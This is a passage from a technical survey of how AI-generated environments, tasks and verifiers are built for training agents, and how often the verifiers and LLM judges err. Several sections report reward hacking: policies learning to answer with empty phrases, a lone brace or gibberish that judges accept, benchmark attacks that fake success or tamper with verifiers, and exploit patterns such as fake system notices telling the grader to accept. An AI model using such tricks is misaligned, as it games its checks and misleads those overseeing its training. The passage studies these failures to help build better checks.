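| 8 billion | none | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| | simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.1% |
| | Agent World Model | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |
| 14 billion | none | 61.3% | 36.7% | 8.4% |
| | simulated by GPT-5 | 67.7% | 31.4% | 10.6% |
| | Agent World Model | 70.2% | 39.0% | 12.3% |

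Environments written in code outperformed environments simulated by a large model in every comparison. They are also faster, because a simulator has to call the model at every step.

Some of the gains are smaller than they seem. The MCP-Universe percentages are based on 179 tasks, so the smallest model improved by one task. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on tasks that need few function calls but only 1 point on those that need the most. Its score on multi-turn conversations rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. The model also got worse at recognising when no available function fits the request, probably because the format rules reward using tools and penalise refusing to.

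EnvScaler, a rival pipeline with 191 environments, did better on τ²-Bench, bringing the same model's score to 39.4%. But it lowered the model's BFCLv3 score to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks EnvScaler relies on overlap with τ²-Bench.

The choice of grader made a large difference:

| Model size | Benchmark | No training | Judge only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
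| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 54.9% | 51.9% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| | τ²-Bench | 15.8% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 53.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| | τ²-Bench | 26.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 61.3% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| | τ²-Bench | 36.7% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

Combining code with a judge gave the best results throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that code alone is better than a judge alone, but their results only partly support this. With the largest model, code alone did slightly worse than the judge alone on every benchmark. On τ²-Bench, that model scored well below its starting point after training with either grader alone. The code-only grader also gave no partial credit, which may explain some of its deficit.

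In use, agents often see only their most recent steps, because long histories take more compute and are distracting. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained their agents on shortened histories, which contained the list of tools and the last three turns. When they trained and tested the smallest model on full histories, it scored 55.4% on BFCLv3 and 15.9% on τ²-Bench, almost the same as with no training. At that size, the environments produced a worthwhile gain only with both the two-part grader and the shortened histories.

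Training the smallest model on just 10 environments badly damaged its performance, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further.

### How DeepSeek builds tasks with a solution attached

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used a similar method in one of its large models a few months earlier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model's technical report, lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents. Most use real tools: 50,275 questions for web search, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub and 5,908 problems to solve in a coding notebook. A model made up both the environment and the instruction for only the remaining 4,417 tasks, about 5%.

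Models wrote the search questions too. One agent researches an obscure subject and writes a question with an answer. Several other agents attempt the question, and a further agent checks all the answers by searching the web. A question is kept only if the checking agent finds the official answer right and every attempt wrong. This selects hard questions, but the attempts would probably also all disagree with the official answer if it were wrong. The quality of the remaining questions therefore depends heavily on the checking agent.

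For the 4,417 invented tasks, an agent builds everything together:

1. It receives a category, such as travel planning, collects data from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a verifier. The solution is a program that may use the tools and ordinary logic but can't read the database directly, so it shows that the tools are enough to solve the task.
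4. It runs the solution and gives the result to the verifier. If the verifier rejects the result, the agent changes the solution or the verifier until they agree.
5. It makes the task harder, updates the solution and verifier, adds tools if necessary, and repeats.

The aim is to produce tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In the report's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget depends on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must stay under 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels have looser rules. A verifier can check a finished plan with a few look-ups, but an agent may have to search many combinations to find one.

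The example also shows that a long list of conditions can make a task look harder than it is. If the agent picks three different cities and a second-day hotel that costs 200–500 yuan, the only remaining condition on that day's spending and ratings is that one restaurant has at least 3.2 stars.

Even so, many of the generated tasks are hard. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that created them, succeeded on only 12% of first attempts, compared with 34% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62% for GPT-5. A model can create tasks that it usually fails because, when creating a task, it can revise the solution until it works. Some failures may also come from verifiers that reject correct answers.

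DeepSeek then used the tasks in reinforcement learning and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 1,827 environments and the 4,417 tasks. A task that the model solves 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time would have about a 10% chance. The filter therefore removes some very hard tasks along with the impossible ones.

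Agent World Model has no such filter. Each of its three agents left 24% to 28% of its training tasks unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but without a known solution to each task, they can't tell which are hard and which are broken.

DeepSeek's checks are much weaker against verifiers that accept wrong answers. A verifier that accepted everything would agree with the solution in step 4, and its task would be kept after the 100 attempts. The agent could create such a verifier by accident, by loosening its rules to make it agree with the solution. No step in the procedure tests the verifier on wrong answers. For its GitHub tasks, by contrast, DeepSeek requires at least one fail-to-pass test, so every accepted set of tests has rejected some faulty code.

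To measure what the invented tasks contribute, DeepSeek took a version of the model from before the final reinforcement learning and trained it on these tasks alone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports substantial improvements on τ²-Bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test of tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and coding, showed no improvement on these benchmarks. This suggests that the variety of the invented environments improved tool use in a way that a large supply of search and coding tasks did not.

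The finished model scored 80.3% on τ²-Bench and 45.9% on MCP-Universe. Those results reflect its entire training, so they don't show how much the 4,417 tasks contributed to them.

### Should a model write the answer or the check?

DeepSeek's agent writes both a solution and a verifier. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two is a better source of reward. The test used reasoning puzzles that need a single answer, such as scheduling problems and paths through a grid, not agents that use tools.

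Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and wrote eight puzzle generators for each. A generator is a program that can produce any number of puzzles at five difficulty levels, with a verifier to check the answers. The same model reviewed the code and questions, then tried to solve the puzzles. He et al. kept a generator only if the model's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose, which removed many puzzles that were trivial or impossible. The remaining 418 generators produced 16,000 training puzzles.

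They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters using three kinds of reward:

| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Answers that the model worked out in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |
| Answers computed by model-written code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Model-written verifiers | 75.2% | 14.6% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, He and colleagues report that training with code raised the model's score from 65.9% to 75.2%, a relative improvement of 14%. Training with answers that the model reasoned out gave a relative improvement of about 4%. The score with code was 6.4 percentage points higher than the score with reasoned answers, or about 9% higher in relative terms.

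The result shows an advantage for running code, but it doesn't clearly show that checking an answer works better than computing one. Verifiers beat computed answers by only 0.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which is within the margin of error, and the harder benchmark shows no clear difference between any of the methods. The two code-based methods may also be more alike than their names suggest. The paper's example verifier solves the puzzle itself by computing the lowest-weight path through a grid, then compares the agent's answer with the result.

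BIG-Bench Hard isn't an entirely independent test either, since He and colleagues drew some of the keywords from its problems. But the trained model also improved on school mathematics, from 82.3% to 91.4%, with no dedicated mathematics data in its training.

As with Agent World Model, variety helped. With the number of puzzles held at about 16,000, 400 generators gave a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 generators and 71.2% for 25.

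### Fixing the solution before the question

Agent World Model writes a task first and then builds an environment where the task should be possible. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), developed at Amazon, reverses this order. It starts with a blueprint that specifies which facts lead to the answer, which of those facts the question will leave out, what misleading information will surround them, and what the verifier will check. It fills the database only after writing this blueprint.

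In the paper's main example, a purchasing manager suspects that a report about his suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region was too favourable. He asks the agent to check "whether they're actually hitting the mark this quarter". His request leaves out the measure, the product group, the quarter and the target, but the blueprint specifies all of them. The agent has to find the metal suppliers' deliveries for the third quarter of 2026, calculate how many arrived on time, and compare the result with the target in a table of company policies.

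The blueprint also includes traps for the agent. Eight deliveries belong to suppliers that have moved to another region, twelve carry a retired product label, and a second policy sets a target of 85% for something other than punctuality. The 96 relevant records span two pages of results, so an agent that reads only the first page gets the wrong total.

Once the database exists, the system calculates the answer from the data. Of the 96 deliveries, 78 were on time, or 81.25%, and the target is 90%. The verifier checks the rate, the target and the conclusion separately, because an agent that used the wrong target of 85% would still correctly conclude that the suppliers had fallen short.

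This order helps to prevent several problems that can arise when the question is written first. The database might lack a fact that the question requires, or it might contain two possible targets without showing which one applies. A judge would then have to decide afterward what the right answer was. Noronha and colleagues require the question and the environment together to contain enough information for the answer, and a validation step looks for other answers that would be equally defensible.

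A verifier built from a blueprint can still be wrong. If the blueprint's logic picks the wrong policy, both the answer and the verifier will be wrong unless validation catches the error. Some of the verifier's checks may also be too strict. In the example, the verifier requires the agent to apply all three filters at once, although applying them one after another would give the same 96 deliveries.

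The other aim is to control difficulty. Noronha and colleagues argue that when a model writes a task in a single pass, models of similar ability can usually solve it however convoluted the wording. They tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 eight attempts at each task from four sets, all using the same seven tools:

| Source of the tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
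| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| AutoGym, easier setting | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder setting | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

A task is hard if the average score is below 0.30 and easy if it is at least 0.80. The harder setting produces more hard tasks. But the easier setting looks more useful for training the model with GRPO, because it produces over three times as many tasks in the middle range, where attempts are most likely to differ in score. AutoGym can also adjust its settings between rounds, making a type of task easier when the success rate falls below 0.30 and harder when it rises above 0.80.

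The paper's experiments measure the tasks' difficulty, their quality, and how well they distinguish between models. They don't measure the tasks' effect on training, so the case for using blueprints as training material is still untested. Tasks that are too easy for Claude Opus 4.6 can also be useful for training a weaker model, as Agent World Model's results show.

### Unfamiliar work and stronger authors

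The three benchmarks used to test Agent World Model include activities its agents never practised, such as talking to a customer, operating a browser and searching the web. But all three test tool use, and the gains were largest where the work resembled the generated tasks. On MCP-Universe, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 22.5% to 35.0% in financial analysis and from 0% to 8.6% in finding locations. Its score in web search fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of one task.

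The choice of scenarios limits what the agents can learn. The pipeline leaves out services whose main value is their content, and it skips login and access permissions. Half of the tasks took Claude Sonnet 4.5 six steps or fewer. DeepSeek's test of its invented tasks also used only tool-use benchmarks. Neither experiment shows whether training on such tasks helps with a research project, a long document or several days of programming.

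The experiments also do not compare model-written tasks with an equal number written by people. Agent World Model's agents did better than untrained agents and agents trained on simulated software, but a few hundred tasks carefully written by people might have improved them more.

It is also unclear how much the method depends on having a strong model write the environments. GPT-5 wrote Agent World Model's environments and judged the agents' attempts, while the largest model trained had 14 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5 passing knowledge to a much smaller model through the tasks and grades. Wang and colleagues also tested environments written by other models. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about as good as GPT-5's, while those from Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, were usable but had more bugs. They compared the quality of these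 environments but did not train agents in them.

DeepSeek's experiment is the best evidence that the model writing the tasks needn't be stronger than the model trained on them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the tasks, and the model that learned from them has the same architecture. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp could collect real data from the internet, run its solutions and revise them, which a model answering from memory can't do. If those advantages are enough, a developer could use each model to prepare tasks for the next without relying on a more capable one.

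## VerifierBench: how often generated tasks and checks are wrong

Agent World Model never attempts the tasks it generates, and DeepSeek never tries its verifiers on wrong answers, so their results don't show how many of the tasks are impossible or how often the checks are wrong. Experiments on other generated tasks and verifiers suggest that both problems are common.

### Solving a task and checking it

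A solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one, including those its author never thought of. In the leap-day example, one agent might repair the faulty line, and another might replace the whole function with a call to Python's standard library. A third might suppress the error, so that the program no longer crashes but stores the wrong date. The verifier has to accept the first two patches and reject the third, so its author must know which features of a solution the task requires and which are optional.

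*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write verifiers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of the tasks, an agent has to call the right functions. In 80, it has to produce a certain result, such as an amended order in a shop's database. The other 47 are software repairs. The model writing the verifier gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task. It has up to 90 minutes to write a program that returns pass or fail, and it can test drafts on its own solutions, but it never sees the benchmark's verifier.

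Yin and colleagues then ran each finished program on hidden attempts, 4,993 in total:

- 222 reference solutions
- 1,344 valid variants, which change the formatting or reach the goal another way
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as half-finished work or a single wrong value
- 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in a check, fake signs of success or interfere with the verifier

The score, in points, is

score = % of valid attempts accepted + % of invalid attempts rejected − 100

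A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, as does one that rejects everything. A perfect verifier scores 100. These are eight of the 19 models tested:

| Model | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
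| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. Resistance to attacks is a poor measure of a verifier's quality, because a verifier that rejects nearly everything also rejects attacks. On software repairs, 17 models accepted no attacks, yet their scores ranged from −26 to 77.

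Function calls were the easiest to check. On average, the models accepted 79% of valid attempts at function calls, 40% at software repairs, and 28% at tasks that change stored data. GPT-5.1 accepted only 10% of valid attempts at tasks that change stored data. It is closely related to GPT-5, which wrote Agent World Model's checks, but those checks may well be better than this result suggests because GPT-5 also designed the databases they inspect.

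The harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best result, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. In a separate comparison, setting GPT-6 Astra to high reasoning effort changed its score by about one point or less, but the model used up its 20 permitted runs in the environment on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4 in the common harness. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, it used all 20 before writing any of the verifier, which left none for testing.

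### Verifiers that reject everything

In the detailed records for nine models, 88–96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task, right or wrong. In the comparison of reasoning effort, between 68 and 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 verifiers rejected every attempt.

To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty verifiers. They chose them to explain particular failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is. All 16 imposed conditions that the task didn't contain:

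- In a banking task, agents may look up a customer's past disputes. One verifier left that tool off its list of permitted tools and rejected all nine valid attempts.
- A verifier for a repair to Django, a Python web framework, rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. All four valid patches did so.
- A shopping task involved an order with three office items. The verifier's list of office words included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected the order.

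Self-testing missed these mistakes. For eight of the verifiers, the model tested only solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption. The model that wrote the Django check, for example, tried a patch to a different file, and it passed. For the other eight, the model never got its verifier to accept a complete valid solution but submitted the verifier anyway.

Carrying out the task first can prevent this. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 made the product exchange that one task asked for and recorded the resulting state of the shop. Its verifier compared other attempts with that state and judged all 17 hidden attempts correctly. In the common harness, the same model never managed to run the exchange but wrote a verifier that relied on it, and that verifier rejected all nine valid attempts. This supports DeepSeek's practice of writing a working solution alongside the verifier.

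Other verifiers are too lenient. One task was to change a user's location while keeping the name and email address the same. Claude Opus 4.8's verifier checked the new location but did not check the other fields closely enough, and it accepted 12 of 18 invalid attempts.

### Why hard tasks need stricter checks

A verifier that rejects every attempt does limited damage under GRPO, because identical scores leave the policy unchanged, and a filter like DeepSeek's would remove the task. Wrongly accepted attempts are harder to spot, and on difficult tasks they can outnumber the correct ones.

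Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 2% of which are correct, and the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5%. The verifier accepts 19 of the 20 correct attempts and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Training therefore rewards 68 attempts, of which 28% are correct. If 50% of the attempts were correct, the same verifier would accept 475 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the rewarded attempts would be correct.

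In general, if p is the true pass rate, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, then

correct share of rewarded attempts = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With b at 5%, this gives:

| True pass rate | Correct share, 5% false positives | Correct share, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Eliminating false negatives would only slightly raise the share of rewarded attempts that are correct, from 28% to 29% in the top row. To raise that share to 90% at a 2% pass rate, a developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.2%.

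This problem is worst when pass rates are very low, and the environment builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed accept tasks with pass rates as low as 2–3%. In the 2% example, the verifier accepts at least one wrong attempt in about 33% of groups of eight, but at least one correct attempt in only 14%.

False positives also let impossible tasks through the filter meant to remove them. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, an impossible task has a 99.4% chance of at least one "success" in 100 attempts, which is enough for DeepSeek's filter to keep it.

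In one of GPT-6 Astra's runs in *VerifierBench*, 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. The other 147 accepted about 97% of valid attempts and 7.5% of invalid ones. If 2% of all attempts were valid, only about 21% of the attempts these 147 rewarded would be valid. Filtering out the verifiers that reject everything therefore almost eliminates false rejections but leaves a serious problem with false acceptances.

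This estimate could be too pessimistic for the start of training, because the benchmark includes deliberate attacks and a policy's early failures may be cruder. But a verifier that accepts a wrong solution once will accept it every time, so the false-positive rate rises if the policy learns to produce that solution more often.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

Even a perfect verifier doesn't help if the task is impossible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and health care, with 6,842 tasks. They searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

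One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed but not the stored cart, and the route to the cart was missing. The check looked for an order marked as placed, but no button could place one.

Impossible tasks make the base-rate problem worse. If half of a set of tasks are impossible and the rest have a 2% pass rate, only 16% of the attempts rewarded by the verifier with 5% error rates are correct, down from 28% when every task has a 2% pass rate. Zhang and colleagues, who trained with PPO, also note that the policy can be penalised for sensible actions on an impossible task until PPO's baseline network learns to predict failure.

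They compared several ways of finding and repairing the defects. The first column of results uses their automatic search for a working sequence of actions, and the second is based on a sample of tasks that they replayed and inspected themselves:

| Checks before training | Tasks that can be completed | Authors' own audit | Minutes per website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 44.8% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 49.6% | 0.5 |
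| One GPT-4 check | 70.4% | 65.9% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 checks | 79.6% | 75.4% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 88.7% | 84.8% | 28 |
| Full verification | 94.8% | 91.7% | 18 |

The fixed rules check for faults such as broken links, unreachable pages and missing database fields. On a set of defects that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand, the rules found only 39%, though 96% of their reports were correct. A single GPT-4 check found 67%, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms, and false alarms can lead to repairs that damage working parts of the site.

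Full verification combines the rules with four GPT-4 checkers, which examine page structure, content, consistency between pages, and whether each task can be completed. When one checker finds a defect, the system has another check the parts that the defect might affect. For example, if a page is missing, the system rechecks the tasks that need it. The system repairs the most serious defects first, unless fixing them depends on other repairs, and checks the affected parts again. It stops when no critical defects remain and every task has a working sequence of actions.

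Most of the improvement comes from this organisation rather than from extra computing, since a reduced version that used about as many tokens as the single GPT-4 check still made 87.4% of tasks possible. The repair process is designed to satisfy the same kind of search that produced the 94.8% figure, so the authors' own audit is an important check. It lowered the figure by only three points.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a very small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the repaired websites. When they rewarded only the final result, it completed 42.6% of tasks on generated websites it hadn't seen. With a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, it completed 58.7%. In the mouse-buying task, the agent gets this credit for visiting the right product, adding it to the cart, filling in the checkout form correctly and placing the order. The environment reads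 most of this from the database, so an agent can't earn points by claiming progress.

The formula for these progress rewards is close to the one Ng and colleagues proved safe, but it leaves out the discount factor, which was 0.99 here.

Repairing impossible tasks mattered at least as much as the dense reward. When Zhang and colleagues removed the checker for impossible tasks but kept the dense reward, only 75.6% of tasks could be completed, and the policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

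The benefit carried over to three outside benchmarks:

| Training environment and reward | WebArena (selected tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, final reward | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, dense reward | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

On WebArena, the most realistic of the three, the gain from repairs alone is within the margin of error.

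The 48.6% figure describes websites that a model wrote in one go, without running them or fixing errors, so it isn't a general rate for generated tasks. Agent World Model runs its code during generation, and only about 4% of its agents' attempts ran into environment errors, though that figure counts attempts rather than impossible tasks.

### Screening verifiers before training

Yin and colleagues needed reliable verdicts to score their models against, so they screened the benchmarks' existing verifiers and their own test cases. Their procedure, Verifier4Verifier, has six checks:

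1. Run the verifier on every test case and investigate any disagreement with the expected verdict.
2. Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict should stay the same.
3. Record which version of the verifier and of the test case produced each verdict.
4. Make sure that no two cases give the verifier identical information but have opposite expected verdicts.
5. Make sure that the cases would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
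6. Change or remove one of the verifier's conditions. At least one verdict should change, or the test cases aren't testing that condition.

The screening removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes, so serious bugs are evidently not limited to model-written verifiers.

Yin and colleagues didn't try the procedure on newly generated verifiers. The procedure needs a good set of labelled attempts for each task, about 22 on average in their benchmark, and a pipeline that makes thousands of tasks would have to generate those attempts too. They suggest that models writing verifiers trace every condition back to the task's requirements, test it with a permitted variation, and save some runs for the final draft. They haven't measured whether these steps work.

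*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates desktop software, describes a simpler test. One model prepares the environment, including its starting state and a reference end state in which the task is complete. Another writes the verifier from the task description, without seeing how the first model reached the end state. The verifier must score the starting state 0 and the end state 1.

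This catches verifiers that accept everything and, as long as the reference end state is correct, those that reject everything. But a bad verifier can still meet the requirement. In the profile task, a program that checks only the location gives the untouched profile 0 and the correctly edited one 1. It would also give 1 if the agent had set the location correctly but deleted the email address. A program that accepts only an exact copy of the reference state also meets the requirement, but it rejects every other valid solution.

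The two models may also misunderstand the task in the same way. If both pick the wrong date for "next Friday" in an instruction, the end state and the verifier will agree, but both will be wrong.

The Tencent team therefore adds two probes. A hard negative is a successful result altered to include a plausible mistake, which the verifier should reject. An alternative positive is a different valid result, which the verifier should accept. If either probe fails, the system can repair the environment, the reference state, the verifier or an ambiguous instruction, then repeat all the tests. Attempts by real agents can reveal further problems.

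The probes address both kinds of error, but only for the variations that a person or model thinks to try. The Django verifier shows how easy it is to miss an important one, since its author's tests all avoided the file that mattered. The Tencent team tries to reduce this risk by keeping the reasoning behind the probes separate from the reasoning that produced the task.

### Echoverse: repairs after each round of attempts

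In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research continue the repairs once agents begin attempting the tasks. AI agents build imitations of applications that usually require a login, such as email, banking and health records, and write tasks for them. Other agents test the applications and tasks. A testing agent operates the application, reads its source code and queries its database, so it can distinguish impossible tasks from those that are merely hard for current models.

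When an agent fails a task, the system checks whether the goal could be reached, whether the records mentioned in the task exist, and whether the verifier checked the right thing. It repairs faults in the environment, the task or the verifier, then uses the remaining failures to decide what the agent needs to practise. If the cause is unclear, it defaults to repair. Repairs must not make a task easier just to raise the pass rate.

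The system groups failures by cause, because one fault can affect many tasks. In a booking application, for example, agents might be unable to operate the control for the number of guests, so every booking that needed a number other than the default would fail. People testing the site might never notice, since the control works for them.

Grading relies mostly on the database. Before the attempt, a program finds the correct answer or the change the agent should make. Afterwards, an LLM judge compares this reference with the agent's answer or with the actual changes to the database. Unlike Agent World Model's judge, this one isn't given the log of the attempt, but it accepts changes beyond those requested. Pandya and colleagues give the harmless example of an agent that stars an email while marking it as read, but accepting extra changes could also let more damaging side effects pass.

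Pandya and colleagues report that repairing a single environment raised the success rate of a model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%. They also ran a smaller experiment comparing simple environments with more complete ones, in which early actions affect what an agent can do later. They tested the trained models on two real websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face. Training in the simple environments lowered the score on Allrecipes from 80% to 75% and left the score on Hugging Face at 48%. Training in the more complete ones raised the scores to 85% and 65%. The drop on Allrecipes is weak evidence that poor environments do harm, because each site had only a few dozen tasks and the drop amounts to about two of them. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face from the more complete environments is more convincing.

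Because the diagnosis starts from failed attempts, it is better at finding impossible tasks and overly strict verifiers than lenient verifiers. When a verifier wrongly accepts an attempt, it looks like a success, so nothing prompts the system to investigate it. On a task with a 2% pass rate, a developer would benefit from inspecting the successes first.

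## LLM judges in maths training: which grading errors a model learns to exploit

Answers that an LLM judge wrongly accepts are easier to find in mathematics than in most subjects, because a program can often compare the final answer with the known one. Researchers can train a model on the judge's scores and use the program only to track how many answers are correct. If the judge's scores rise while accuracy falls, the model is exploiting the judge.

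Developers use LLM judges in maths because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on a strong model's answers. Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected 5–22% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. On general science questions, they rejected 42–65%. In one case, a checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. An LLM judge that sees the reference answer can recognise such equivalents.

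### Judges that accept a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments), and many were just an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the question and the reference answer but kept marking these responses correct.

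Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in three other languages. They paired each one with thousands of questions from five datasets, three of them mathematical:

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|
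| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The same judge can be reliable on one dataset and unreliable on another. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space as the answer to a general-knowledge question, but it accepted one for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a high-school mathematics dataset.

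Ordinary accuracy tests miss this flaw because they use genuine attempts, which rarely consist of only a colon. On those attempts, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did. A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted about five times as many empty answers as the 7-billion one, and judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave the best balance.

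Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked much better in maths. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it cut the larger judge's rate from 87.6% to zero. One possible explanation is that a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and outputs "yes". On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, hiding it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

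### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A rule-based checker graded every answer, and an LLM judge regraded only those the checker rejected. With a small general-purpose model as the judge, the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when it was trained with the checker alone.

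They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Among the answers that the checker had rejected, the judge now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

Training with the improved judge looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the judge's scores shot up, while accuracy fell steeply according to GPT-4o, which independently graded samples from each checkpoint. The policy had started answering with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely better than with the checker alone. On a second maths dataset, the policy did worse with the improved judge, reaching 55.5%, than with the checker alone, where it reached 58.7%.

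The original judge had similar flaws. In a separate test on 471 problems, it accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version, and it accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version did. Yet the policy never exploited these flaws, and Huang and colleagues suspect it wasn't strong enough to find them.

The comparison doesn't establish that training a judge for accuracy makes it easier to fool, because only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can greatly increase false acceptances in maths.

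### Exposure: how often a mistake earns a reward

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that follow the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model being trained would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. A pattern is a type of empty or misleading answer, such as a lone punctuation mark. Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training, based on the 256 responses per step used in their experiments.

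That pattern doesn't have to be the policy's most frequent or the judge's favourite. Take three patterns and the rates at which one of their judges, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepts them. The policy's rates in this example are invented:

| Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system notice telling the grader to accept | 3% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Claim of authority | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
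| False explanation | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

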